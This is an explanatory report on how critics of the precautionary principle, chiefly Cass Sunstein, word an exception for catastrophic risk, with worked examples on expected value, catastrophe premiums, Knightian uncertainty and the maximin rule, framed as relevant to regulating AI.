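# How critics of the precautionary principle word their exception for catastrophe, and what it means for AI

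## What critics of the precautionary principle reject and why they keep an exception

The precautionary principle concerns how governments should treat activities that may cause harm when nobody has yet proved that they do. Its everyday form is "better safe than sorry". German environmental policy rested on an early version, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s. By 2003 at least fourteen international documents contained a version of it, and the European Commission had formally adopted it. It has drawn heavy criticism, much of it from American lawyers, economists and policy analysts.

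Many of these critics reject precaution as a general rule for regulation but accept extra precaution when the possible harm is catastrophic. This is the catastrophe exception. Its wording differs a good deal from one critic to another, and the wording determines which hazards qualify. This matters for artificial intelligence, which some people think carries a risk of human extinction to which nobody can assign a probability. Whether a critic who opposes precaution for pesticides or modified crops must accept it for AI depends on exactly what their exception requires.

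### The weak and the strong principle

The usual example of the weak precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The governments at Rio agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The weak principle applies the same rule beyond the environment. It removes one excuse for doing nothing, but a government can still decline to act because the measure costs too much or because the damage would be small and easy to repair.

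In January 1998 a group of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists met at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin, and agreed on a more demanding version of the principle. Their declaration, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if the science of cause and effect is incomplete. It doesn't require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. It also places the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity instead of the public.

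The strong precautionary principle is the view that a possible hazard must be regulated unless its proponent shows that it is safe. How strict this is depends on what the proponent has to show. Brent Blackwelder, then president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, described a very strict standard to the US Senate in 2002. He said that if an activity risks significant damage and the science is uncertain, it should wait until evidence shows that the damage will not occur.

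There are versions in between. The legal scholar Richard Stewart separates four, which Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, sets out:

- Uncertainty does not prevent regulation of an activity that poses a risk of substantial harm.
- Regulators leave a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted adverse effects.
- Regulators require the best available technology for an uncertain but potentially substantial harm, unless the proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk.
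- Regulators prohibit the activity on the same terms.

The list is useful because it separates what triggers the principle from how the government then responds. Someone could accept a very low trigger for publishing information about a danger and a much higher one for a ban.

Cass Sunstein, the American legal scholar whose objection is the starting point for most of this debate, accepts the weak principle. He calls it a truism, but a useful one, because companies and members of the public sometimes demand certainty before anyone spends money. In one survey from the late 1990s, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure the problem was real. In his view, the remaining task for the weak principle is to match the response to the evidence. Thin evidence might justify more research, better evidence a duty to disclose, and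 stronger evidence regulatory controls.

He criticizes the strong principle, which he takes to require regulating any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He adds a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility to keep the principle from being absurd. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group that defends precaution, thinks nobody would argue for a principle against "any risk", and points out that Rio covers only serious or irreversible harm. That is a fair defense of Rio, but Wingspread has no such limit.

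### The paralysis objection

Some critics argue that the strong principle leads to bad policy, while Sunstein argues that it leads to no policy at all. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002), an article for the magazine *Regulation*, gives the shortest version of his argument and uses genetically modified food as one of its examples.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow genetically modified crops. Some people fear serious ecological damage and large health risks, and no authoritative evidence shows that the chance of serious harm is close to zero. Under the strong precautionary principle, the growers must show that the crops are safe. They can't, so the government must restrict the crops.

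The same rule applies to the ban itself. Modified crops may make food cheaper and healthier, and many people believe that keeping them out would lead to numerous deaths, with a small chance of many more. That belief could be wrong, but the strong principle applies even when the evidence of harm is speculative. Nobody can prove the ban harmless, so under the principle the government must not ban the crops either.

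A compromise also creates risks. If the government allows a few crops and spends ten years testing the rest, it keeps some of the ecological risk, gives up some of the food, and pays for the testing. The spending is itself a hazard, because richer societies tend to be healthier. Sunstein cites estimates that every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory cost leads to one extra death; at $7 million per death, a $200 million regulation would lead to nearly thirty deaths. So the principle forbids allowing the crops, banning them and everything in between. Sunstein claims only that the strong principle cannot decide the matter, not that modified food is safe or that its benefits outweigh its risks.

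The cost estimates are the weakest part of this argument. Sunstein admits that researchers dispute both the effect and the mechanism behind it, and he endorses no figure. A defender of the strong principle has little ground to object, though, since anyone who acts on speculative evidence about crops has to act on speculative evidence about spending too. The argument also works without the estimates, because slow approval of new drugs keeps useful medicines from patients, and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

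A better defense of the principle would count the harms of a new activity but not the harms of going without it, so that the principle would give clear instructions again. Sunstein thinks people already apply it this way, mostly without noticing, because they feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, assume that nature is benign, and focus on dangers that come easily to mind. These habits don't justify ignoring the deaths caused by going without the activity. If governments have a stronger duty to prevent new harms than to secure new benefits, that would be a reason to do so, but it is a separate moral claim that would need its own defense. The Wingspread group did ask decision-makers to examine every alternative, "including no action", but gave no rule for cases where each alternative carries a threat of its own.

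### Why a rule limited to catastrophe escapes

The paralysis objection depends on a trigger so low that every option sets it off. Raise the trigger and the contradiction goes away.

A rule always leaves at least one option open if it forbids an option only when that option's worst outcome is far worse than anything the alternatives could cause. This is because two outcomes cannot each be far worse than the other. For example, if an activity might kill ten million people and a ban on it might at worst kill a thousand through lost benefits, the rule forbids the activity but not the ban.

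However, the rule often gives no answer, because it only helps when one harm is far worse than the other. If the activity might kill a thousand people and banning it might kill eight hundred, the government has to compare the harms in some other way. The rule also gives no answer when the precaution might itself cause a catastrophe of similar size.

Sunstein leaves room for such a rule in the same article in which he attacks the strong principle. He writes that a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths "deserves extremely serious attention". The expected toll is one death, so he seems willing to give the danger more weight than the average alone would suggest. He also says that a huge investment against a one in a billion chance makes no sense "unless the harm would be truly catastrophic". Finally, he considers a defender's argument that global warming is a much greater danger than the effort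 to cut emissions. Sunstein thinks this argument points toward a sensible reworking of the principle, which would pay careful attention to improbable catastrophes and weigh all the risks involved.

He warns, however, that a precautionary principle with amendments like these looks more and more like ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. This is a problem for any catastrophe exception, because one that always leads to the same decisions as cost-benefit analysis isn't really an exception.

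### Risk, uncertainty and two ways to choose

How much weight to give a possible catastrophe depends partly on what people know about its probability. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, adds a category between the two and treats ignorance as separate from both. The first four terms below describe states of knowledge, and the last two are tools for making decisions.

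| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | People can state both the outcomes and their probabilities | Each of 10 million people faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of death: 100 deaths on average |
| Bounded uncertainty | People know only that a probability lies within a range | The chance is between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 20,000 for each of 10 million people: 250 to 500 deaths on average |
| Knightian uncertainty | People can name the outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities | An urn holds 250 balls, blue and green in unknown proportion; drawing blue wins $1,000 and drawing green loses $1,000 |
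| Ignorance | People do not know even the kinds or sizes of the possible harms | An urn holds 250 sealed tickets, and nobody knows what penalty any of them carries |
| Expected value | The sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability | A 1% chance of losing $1,980 has an expected value of −$19.80 |
| Maximin | The rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad | An option that pays 10 or −5 beats one that pays 15 or −6 |

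The boundary between risk and uncertainty is not sharp. If we know that a probability lies between 1.99% and 2%, the situation is close to risk; if we know only that it lies between 1% and 99%, the situation is close to pure Knightian uncertainty. Terms also vary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* classes imprecise probabilities as uncertainty, with no separate category for ranges, and Sunstein's 2003 article uses "minimax" for what he later calls "maximin". A hazard can also move between categories as people study it, which is sometimes a reason to wait and learn, though people may die during the wait.

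Expected value and maximin can lead to opposite choices. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, one option yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while the other yields 15 and 5. Someone following maximin takes the first option, because its worst outcome, 6, is better than the other's, 5. If the first scenario has a probability of 0.99, the expected values are 6.99 and 14.90. Giving up that much to avoid a one-point drop looks foolish, but much less so if the 5 stands for an outcome nobody could accept. And if nobody can assign the probabilities, nobody can calculate the expected values. In *Maximin*, even Sunstein (2020), who thinks the rule is terrible for regulation in general, finds it tempting in that situation.

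Even when people know the probabilities, they don't always choose by expected value. Offered a sure loss of $20 or a 1% chance of losing $1,980, most take the sure loss, although it is twenty cents worse in expected value. They buy insurance for much the same reason. A government that follows its citizens' judgment will pay extra to avoid rare disasters, which is one motive for a catastrophe exception. This motive doesn't justify the strong precautionary principle, because a cautious government still faces risks whether it acts or not.

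### The critics and the five inputs

In this report, a critic is anyone who rejects the strong principle as a general rule for regulation, even if they accept the weak principle. Critics reject the strong principle for different reasons and want different things in its place.

Sunstein rejects the precautionary principle, and in 2003 he declined to offer any replacement. Two years later, in *Laws of Fear*, he proposed a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks and close attention to costs and benefits for all others.

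Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, favors weighing costs and benefits. So do the law professor Jonathan Wiener and the risk analyst John Graham, who particularly emphasize the new dangers that a precaution can create. Speaking as a Bush administration official in January 2002, Graham said that the US government supported precautionary approaches but recognized no universal precautionary principle, which he compared to a unicorn.

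Three other critics oppose precaution more broadly and make the narrowest exceptions for catastrophe. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in the 1980s that trying to make things safer can increase danger. Indur Goklany, a policy analyst, warned that banning the insecticide DDT could lead to more malaria in poor countries. Adam Thierer, who writes on technology policy, wants governments to allow innovation by default.

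Each critic's exception works as a test. Facts about a hazard go in, and a decision rule comes out, such as "spend up to the expected loss" or "avoid the worst case". Five inputs are enough to compare them:

- Severity: how bad the worst outcome would be.
- Probability: how likely it is, and whether there is a level below which a critic would ignore it.
- Knowledge: whether the situation is one of risk, bounded uncertainty, Knightian uncertainty or ignorance.
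- Irreversibility: whether anyone could undo the damage.
- Cost: what the precaution takes in money, lost benefits and new risks.

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration already includes four of these, since it refers to serious damage, irreversible damage, scientific certainty and cost-effectiveness. Probability is missing, because the principle requires only a "threat" and sets no minimum likelihood.

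Critics also have to weigh the probability, the harm and the cost of a precaution together. A one in a million chance of ten million deaths comes to ten deaths on average. At $5 million a life, a figure that appears in one of the studies Sunstein cites, the expected loss is $50 million. Expected value alone justifies a $10 million precaution, without an exception for catastrophe. To justify a $1 billion precaution, a critic would need a reason to pay twenty times the expected loss.

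## Sunstein's exception when probabilities are known

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, published the year after *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2006) worked out his exception at greater length and renamed it the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. Under it, governments should take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. Of the principle's several forms, the two milder ones apply when people can put a probability on the danger, and a stronger one applies when they can't.

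Sunstein sets the severity threshold at hundreds of thousands of deaths or more. Posner sets his much higher, reserving the word "catastrophe" for threats to human survival. A severe flu pandemic would meet Sunstein's threshold, but an industrial accident that killed 10,000 people would not. His own example from 2002, a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, falls just short. The threshold applies to the number of deaths if the worst happened, so a danger can qualify even when it is so unlikely that the expected number of deaths is small.

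### Full weight for improbable disasters

Under the first form, a government should take the expected value of a catastrophe seriously. Sunstein illustrates this with three problems that have the same expected loss if a life is valued at $6 million.

| Danger | Calculation | Expected deaths | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths | 200,000,000 × 0.000001 | 200 | $1.2 billion |
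| A 50% chance of 400 deaths | 400 × 0.5 | 200 | $1.2 billion |
| 200 certain deaths | 200 × 1 | 200 | $1.2 billion |

Under the first form, the government should be willing to spend up to $1.2 billion to eliminate any of the three problems, with the same limit for the catastrophe as for the other two. If a measure would only halve the danger, the limit is $600 million. The government also has to subtract any deaths the measure would cause from its benefit.

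Sunstein states this as a principle because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Officials who treat a one-in-a-million chance as zero will spend nothing on the first problem and perhaps $1 billion on the third. The first form would change their decisions a great deal. It would change nothing for an agency that already does its cost-benefit analysis properly, so strictly speaking it isn't an exception. The severity threshold makes no difference here either, since an agency should use the same arithmetic for 400 deaths as for 200 million.

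The probability in the first problem is also much harder to estimate than in the other two. If the true chance is one in 10 million instead of one in a million, the expected loss falls to $120 million, and a $1 billion precaution that looked worthwhile would cost far more than the expected loss. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $12 billion. An estimate of 50%, by contrast, can't be too low by more than a factor of two. So although the three problems look identical in the table, a government would have much better reason to trust its figure for the second than for the first.

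### The catastrophe premium

The second form lets the government spend more than the expected loss. Sunstein gives several reasons for this extra amount, the catastrophe premium.

One reason is that mass death causes further losses. If 200 million people died, the survivors might also lose their hospitals, food supply, savings and government. Four hundred deaths spread over a large country would not have that effect. This is a good reason to spend more on the first problem, but it mostly shows that $1.2 billion was too low an estimate of the expected loss. If the collapse that followed killed another 50 million people, a one-in-a-million probability would add 50 expected deaths, or $300 million, and raise the total to $1.5 billion. An analyst who counted all these losses would reach that figure without adding a premium.

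Risk aversion, by contrast, would justify a premium even after the analyst had counted everything. People accept a small average loss when they buy insurance, and a society might do the same to reduce the risk of its own destruction.

Sunstein also doubts that the usual value of a life applies to mass death. Economists often get this value from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. If workers want $600 more a year to accept an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the implied value of a life is $6 million. If the first of the three problems threatens a country of 300 million people, each person has a 1 in 1.5 million chance of dying from it, and at the workers' rate, removing that risk is worth only $4 to each of them. But the workers were considering only their own deaths, in a world that would otherwise carry on as before. Someone might well pay more than $4 to avoid a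 danger that would also kill most of the people they know. That seems plausible to me as a guess about people's preferences, but the wage studies can't confirm it, and it doesn't show how much higher than $6 million the right figure should be.

It is easy to overlook that money spent on a premium could save lives elsewhere. Suppose the government pays $2.4 billion to eliminate the first danger, twice the expected loss. If it could have saved lives elsewhere at $6 million each, that money would have saved 400 people, while the precaution saves 200 on average. A defender of the premium has to explain why avoiding one terrible outcome justifies an average of 200 more deaths. Secondary losses might justify it, if they are large enough. Risk aversion alone is harder to defend as a reason, because the people who die for lack of the money don't benefit from the reassurance that the precaution gives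 others.

Sunstein leaves the size of the premium open. The first form clearly rules out a $2 billion precaution against the first danger. Under the second form, two people can accept the principle and all the facts and still disagree.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, still thinks that a limited degree of risk aversion might support "some modest forms" of the principle. He shows why the aversion has to be limited with a choice between two options. Option A offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and welfare and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. Option B offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Someone who puts avoiding the worst case above everything else would have to choose B, which almost nobody would want. The chance of disaster under A is one in a million, the same as in the first of the three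 problems.

### Political delay

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives another argument for precaution that doesn't depend on how anyone values a catastrophe. He points out that politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and its benefits arrive in the distant future. The voters who pay for it can punish the government at the next election, while many of the people it protects are too young to vote or not yet born.

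Climate change is the main example. Energy prices rise at once, but the warming this helps prevent may be decades away. A principle of acting on catastrophic dangers could counteract officials' bias toward the short term. The argument is less convincing for terrorism and avian flu, two of Sunstein's other examples, because an attack or outbreak could come within a politician's own term.

Delay can also be reasonable. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, cites an earlier estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that waiting ten years to cut emissions would cause a "trivially small" net loss. If they were right, a government that waited was not necessarily giving in to political pressure. So the argument needs an independent estimate of the cost of delay. With that estimate, it supports spending promptly, up to the expected loss. It doesn't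 support spending more unless officials are so prone to delay that a rule deliberately biased toward action would bring them closer to the right amount.

### The conditions of 2020

In *Maximin*, Sunstein starts with the maximin rule and lists four conditions under which it becomes attractive. One concerns Knightian uncertainty, but the other three can all arise when people know the probabilities.

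The first is that the worst case is very bad and not improbable. A 10% chance of a million deaths has an expected toll of 100,000 deaths, or $600 billion at $6 million a life, so a $100 billion precaution that eliminates the danger easily passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Maximin leads to the same choice, since losing $100 billion is better than losing a million people.

The second condition is that the worst case is highly improbable but bad enough to justify eliminating it on expected value. A one in 100,000 chance of a billion deaths has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, or $60 billion. A $50 billion precaution would pass a cost-benefit test. A $100 billion precaution would fail it, but maximin would still recommend it, because the worst outcome without the precaution is far worse than spending $100 billion. In these two conditions, Sunstein accepts maximin's answer only where expected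 value gives the same one, and his wording includes no catastrophe premium. The two conditions in effect restate the first form of 2006.

The third condition is that the probability distribution has a "fat tail". In a November 2019 draft, Sunstein described a fat tail as one in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. The definition in the published article requires only that very bad outcomes are more probable than usual. The later definition is better, because even in a fat-tailed distribution the worst disasters are normally rarer than moderate ones, although their probability falls more slowly with severity than one might expect.

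The invented figures below show why this matters. In both distributions the smallest disaster has the same probability.

| Deaths | Chance with a thin tail | Expected deaths | Chance with a fat tail | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.001 | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

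An analyst who counted only the smallest disaster would miss about 1% of the expected toll with the thin tail and two thirds of it with the fat tail. Even with the fat tail, the largest disaster is 10,000 times less likely than the smallest, so that tail wouldn't meet the definition in the draft. On climate policy, Sunstein cites the economist Martin Weitzman for the point that including the risk of catastrophe dramatically changes the assessment of what to do.

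A fat tail may therefore justify a much larger precaution than the ordinary disasters would, but the justification is still expected value. The government also still has to consider what it gives up. Sunstein warns that eliminating a danger can be very costly or can eliminate very large gains, and that some technologies offer a small chance of an extraordinarily high payoff, which he calls a "miracle". Suppose that the technology behind the fat-tailed danger in the table also has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 million lives. That chance would save 10 lives in expectation, as many as the worst disaster would take in expectation. A ban would eliminate both, so the case for it would depend on the smaller disasters and the technology's other benefits.

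## Sunstein's exception when probabilities are unknown

The milder forms of Sunstein's principle require officials to multiply a loss by its probability. Under Knightian uncertainty they don't know the probability, so they can't calculate an expected loss to spend up to or add a premium to. For these cases Sunstein turns to maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. Since 2005 he has worded this stronger exception in several ways, which differ in how bad the worst case must be, how little officials must know, and how much the precaution may cost.

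### The wording from 2005 to 2020

Sunstein (2005) gave an early version of the exception in a January review essay, *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*. He gave cost-benefit analysis a qualified defense but found two serious problems with it. The amount people will pay for protection is sometimes the wrong measure of its value, and regulators can't always assign probabilities to environmental outcomes, which leaves them unable to do the analysis at all. When the probabilities are unknown, he wrote, regulators "might do well to follow the maximin principle". His wording there sets no other condition, so a pesticide that might at worst make a few hundred people ill would qualify if nobody knew how likely this was.

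The Anti-Catastrophe Principle came later, in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of *Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2005). Sunstein recommended it to citizens who face catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. This test is narrower because it excludes the pesticide. He still called maximin appealing "whenever uncertainty is present", but thought it particularly important in regulation when the outcomes would be extremely bad. His example was global warming, where he counted the missing probabilities as one reason for aggressive measures.

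A year later, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein raised the severity threshold to hundreds of thousands of deaths and added milder forms of the principle for hazards with known probabilities. The principle covered more hazards overall, but he reserved its strongest form for those with unknown probabilities.

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein instead starts by rejecting the maximin rule for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off, and treats Knightian uncertainty as one of the exceptions. His warning about high costs and lost gains applies to that exception too, so this wording is much stricter about cost than that of *Laws of Fear*.

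Sunstein loosened the wording again in *Averting Catastrophe*, a book on covid-19, climate change and other potential disasters. He says maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is "too disastrous to contemplate". The severity condition is still strict, but officials facing a new danger nearly always lack important information, even when they could roughly estimate its probability.

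### What officials can try before maximin

Officials may lack a probability because the event is unique, with no past cases to count, because it depends on unpredictable interactions between the parts of a system, or because so many factors affect the result that any number would be a guess. In the 2024 essay that contains his fullest treatment of the problem, Sunstein borrows an example from the political theorist Jon Elster. A political scientist could name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would want to act on it.

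The economist John Maynard Keynes listed three habits that people fall back on when probabilities are unknown. They assume that the future will resemble the present, trust that prices already reflect what is coming, and copy what everyone else seems to believe. He thought all three habits were liable to collapse because people know so little about the future.

Officials can also wait for better information, but if they don't know how likely the danger is, they usually can't work out how bad the consequences of waiting would be either.

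If officials know the range of possible costs and benefits, they can sometimes decide without probabilities, using what Sunstein calls breakeven analysis. Suppose that a cybersecurity rule would cost $100 million and that its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth having because even the lowest possible benefit exceeds the cost. For the same reason, a government shouldn't ban a technology that costs society $500 million and yields between $600 million and $500 billion. The method fails when the ranges overlap. If a technology could do anything from no harm to causing human extinction, and its benefits could be anything from zero to $2 trillion, the ranges alone don't show whether a government should ban it.

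Another rule, the Principle of Insufficient Reason, treats all the outcomes as equally likely when there is no reason to think otherwise. Sunstein calls it essentially arbitrary. Someone who lists two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, gives catastrophe a 50% chance, but if they split "no catastrophe" into moderate harm and no harm, the chance falls to 33%, even though they have learned nothing new about the danger.

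### Rawls's three conditions

Sunstein builds his case for maximin on the work of the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. He thought they would concentrate on the worst place they might end up in. But he defended this way of choosing only for situations with three features:

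- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, or people are extremely unsure of the ones they assign.
- The chooser cares very little, if at all, about gaining anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

In such a situation the chooser has something terrible to lose and almost nothing to win, and can't point to favorable odds as a reason to gamble. Sunstein compares it to a "negative freeroll", a bet that you can lose but can't really win. Rawls called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and thought the case for it was clearest when all three features were present to the highest degree.

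The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to regulation in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He argued that when all three hold, governments should take precautions against the worst case, provided it is realistic. In his example, you choose between two options. Under option A, you either receive $100 or get shot. Under option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you follow maximin, you choose B, and that seems right when you don't know the probabilities, since an extra $50 is worth very little compared with your life.

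Sunstein points out that the choice depends heavily on the probabilities being unknown. Suppose that A had a 99.99999% chance of paying the $100 and that B was just as likely to end in the slap. The remaining chance of being shot is one in 10 million, an expected loss of 60 cents if a life is worth $6 million. A might then be the better choice.

Gardiner thought that climate change met all three conditions. The climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage may be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilizing emissions, though large, seemed manageable, especially compared with the possible damage. The claim about cost is doubtful, because Rawls's chooser cares little about what he gives up, while a government may care a great deal about a cost it can manage. Sunstein finds it implausible that people would care so little in the case of climate change, because he thinks that following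 maximin would mean far higher energy prices, and probably more poverty and unemployment. If Gardiner meant only that the cost is small compared with the catastrophe, he had already replaced Rawls's condition with a comparison of the kind Sunstein eventually makes.

Elster had made a similar argument about nuclear power in 1983. He thought that if nobody knows the probabilities and the options have equally good best outcomes, it is rational to act as if the worst will happen. A cautious chooser then gives up nothing when things go well, so Elster didn't need Rawls's condition about gains. But the argument requires that the best outcomes really are equal. Elster dismissed sun, wind and water as "interesting side options", and Sunstein asks what probability he had in mind. Sunstein thinks that nuclear power and modified crops now look badly out of date as examples for maximin. He takes this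 as a warning about applying the rule to particular technologies, not as an objection to the reasoning behind it.

### Four objections to maximin

Sunstein discusses four objections, starting with the one he finds least forceful.

That objection is that the argument is trivial. If people could remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1, they should obviously pay, and they don't need a principle to know that. Rawls's conditions seem to confine maximin to cases like this. Sunstein agrees that policy disputes rarely look this way, because removing the danger usually means giving something up. To eliminate the worst case for every pandemic risk, a government might have to keep people at home day after day. He concludes that maximin can help with such disputes only if its defenders drop the condition that the chooser cares little for gains. But that condition explained why nobody would mind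 following the rule, so without it they need another way to deal with the loss.

Economists including Richard Musgrave made a different objection to Rawls. Musgrave argued that people would follow maximin only if they were infinitely averse to risk, when they may accept a lower minimum for a chance of larger gains. Sunstein's example of a choice between near-certain misery and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster illustrates the objection. He replies that the probabilities in this example are known, so it isn't a case of Knightian uncertainty. When people don't know the odds, following maximin doesn't mean rejecting odds they know to be good. He admits that the objection could apply under bounded uncertainty. If officials know that the chance of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, an unqualified maximin rule could still require them to eliminate that risk.

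His reply is correct, but maximin is still troubling. A person who follows it without knowing anything about the odds could give up a fortune to make the worst outcome very slightly better. That looks unreasonable whether or not it counts as risk aversion.

Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, thought that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every event, because their choices reveal those probabilities. Someone who drives instead of flying, or takes a dangerous job, has implicitly judged how likely the dangers are. Sunstein accepts this but thinks it misses Knight's point, which was about objective probabilities. An observer could also infer probabilities from the choices Sunstein's two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that wouldn't show that the dogs never face uncertainty.

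The dogs show that a number inferred from behavior may have no evidence behind it, but officials may still need such numbers. A government that bans a technology is acting as if the danger were likely enough to justify the ban, and a follower of Friedman could reply that it should state that probability and defend it. Sunstein, again following Elster, answers that being able to get a number out of someone doesn't make it rational to act on it. The two sides disagree about whether a badly supported probability is better than none. Stating one lets other people challenge it, but it can also make a guess look like knowledge.

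Sunstein thinks the strongest objection is that Knightian uncertainty is rare. For food safety, workplace accidents and air pollution, agencies have plenty of past cases from which to estimate probabilities. For newer dangers, they can often give a range, such as 1% to 5%, or assign probabilities to the probabilities. Suppose officials think a danger is equally likely to have a 2% or a 30% chance of happening. The average is 16%, which they can treat as an ordinary risk. Sunstein largely agrees that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation. He replies only that exotic cases do arise and that we are living with some of them.

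Agreeing to this weakens his position more than it may seem, because his answer to Musgrave's objection about infinite risk aversion works only for pure uncertainty. If most hard cases involve a range of probabilities instead, the objection applies to an unqualified maximin rule in most of them.

### How much worse, and what is lost

Sunstein therefore makes the use of maximin depend on how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and on what people lose by following maximin. He thinks officials can often judge both even if they can't say how likely anything is. He intends the test for pure Knightian uncertainty and for situations close to it, including bounded uncertainty. That is looser than the wording of *Laws of Fear*, which required that nobody could assign probabilities.

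Sunstein gives an example with two options and unknown probabilities. The first yields 10 at best and −5 at worst. The second yields 15 at best and −6 at worst. If you follow maximin, you take the first option because its worst outcome is better. Whether that is sensible depends on what the numbers mean. You have little reason to take the first option if 15 is much better than 10 and you would hardly notice the difference between −5 and −6, but you have a very good reason if that difference is a matter of life and death.

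To see how much answering the two questions settles, we can work out how likely the bad outcome must be for the cautious option to have the higher expected value. Suppose the bad outcome has the same probability, p, under both options. The cautious option then has an expected value of 10 − 15p, and the other has 15 − 21p. These are equal when p is 5/6, so the cautious option does better on average only if the bad outcome is more than about 83% likely.

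More generally, if the cautious option loses L when things go well and gains G when things go badly, the breakeven probability is L ÷ (L + G). Sunstein asks what people lose, which concerns L, and how much worse the worst case is, which concerns G.

The table applies this formula to his example and to a variant in which −1,000 replaces −6. It also includes Gardiner's choice, with a life valued at $6 million and the slap ignored. The last row is another of Sunstein's examples, in which allowing a new technology would be $2 billion a year better than banning it in the best case and $10 million a year worse in the worst case.

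| Cautious option | Alternative | L | G | Breakeven probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or −5 | 15 or −6 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| 10 or −5 | 15 or −1,000 | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| $50 or a slap | $100 or death | $50 | $6 million | About 1 in 120,000 |
| Ban the technology | Allow it | $2 billion | $10 million | 99.5% |

If officials follow maximin, they ban the technology, because allowing it has the worse worst case. But the ban would pay off on average only if the probability of the loss were above 99.5%, so officials can see that it is a bad bet without knowing the probability. Sunstein also concludes, without this calculation, that officials might reject maximin if a $10 million loss isn't a big deal. In such cases he would even consider maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome.

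The test requires officials to know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, not just which is worse. Sunstein admits they won't always know this. It may be hard, for example, to compare the losses from a pandemic with the losses from enormous spending to control it.

Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense under three conditions: the worst case under one option is much worse than the worst case under the other, the possible gains from the two options are not hugely different, and following maximin does not cause extremely significant losses. These conditions are looser than Rawls's, because officials may care a good deal about what they give up as long as it isn't extreme, but they limit losses more strictly than *Laws of Fear* does. They don't mention a number of deaths, and one worst case can be much worse than another without being a catastrophe, as a loss of $1 billion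 is much worse than a loss of $1 million. Sunstein returns to catastrophe only at the end of the essay, when he says what officials may do.

### Limits on cost

Sunstein uses an example to show why the cost of precautions must count. A society faces twenty possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, and twenty bad or extremely bad but not catastrophic hazards with known probabilities ranging from 1% to 90%. It can eliminate any of the forty, but only at a high cost. Under maximin, it should spend a great deal on each of the possible catastrophes. After paying for even one, it might have nothing left for an extremely bad hazard with a 90% chance of happening. If it kept following the rule, it could end up in real poverty.

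The result is stranger still if each of the twenty possible catastrophes could kill everyone and the society can afford to eliminate only nineteen. Strict maximin considers only the worst outcome, which is still extinction, so it gives the society no reason to prefer eliminating nineteen dangers to eliminating none, even though eliminating nineteen would make extinction less likely.

People may not choose by maximin either. Sunstein mentions some evidence that, at least in surveys, they follow the Principle of Insufficient Reason. In the example with 10 and −5, someone following that principle would treat the best and worst outcomes as equally likely, value the first option at 2.5 and the second at 4.5, and choose the second.

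Surveys like these can show what people prefer, but they may show little about what is rational, as Sunstein says of such evidence in general. The stakes also matter, because someone can reject maximin when the worst case is mild and still want it when the worst case is a catastrophe.

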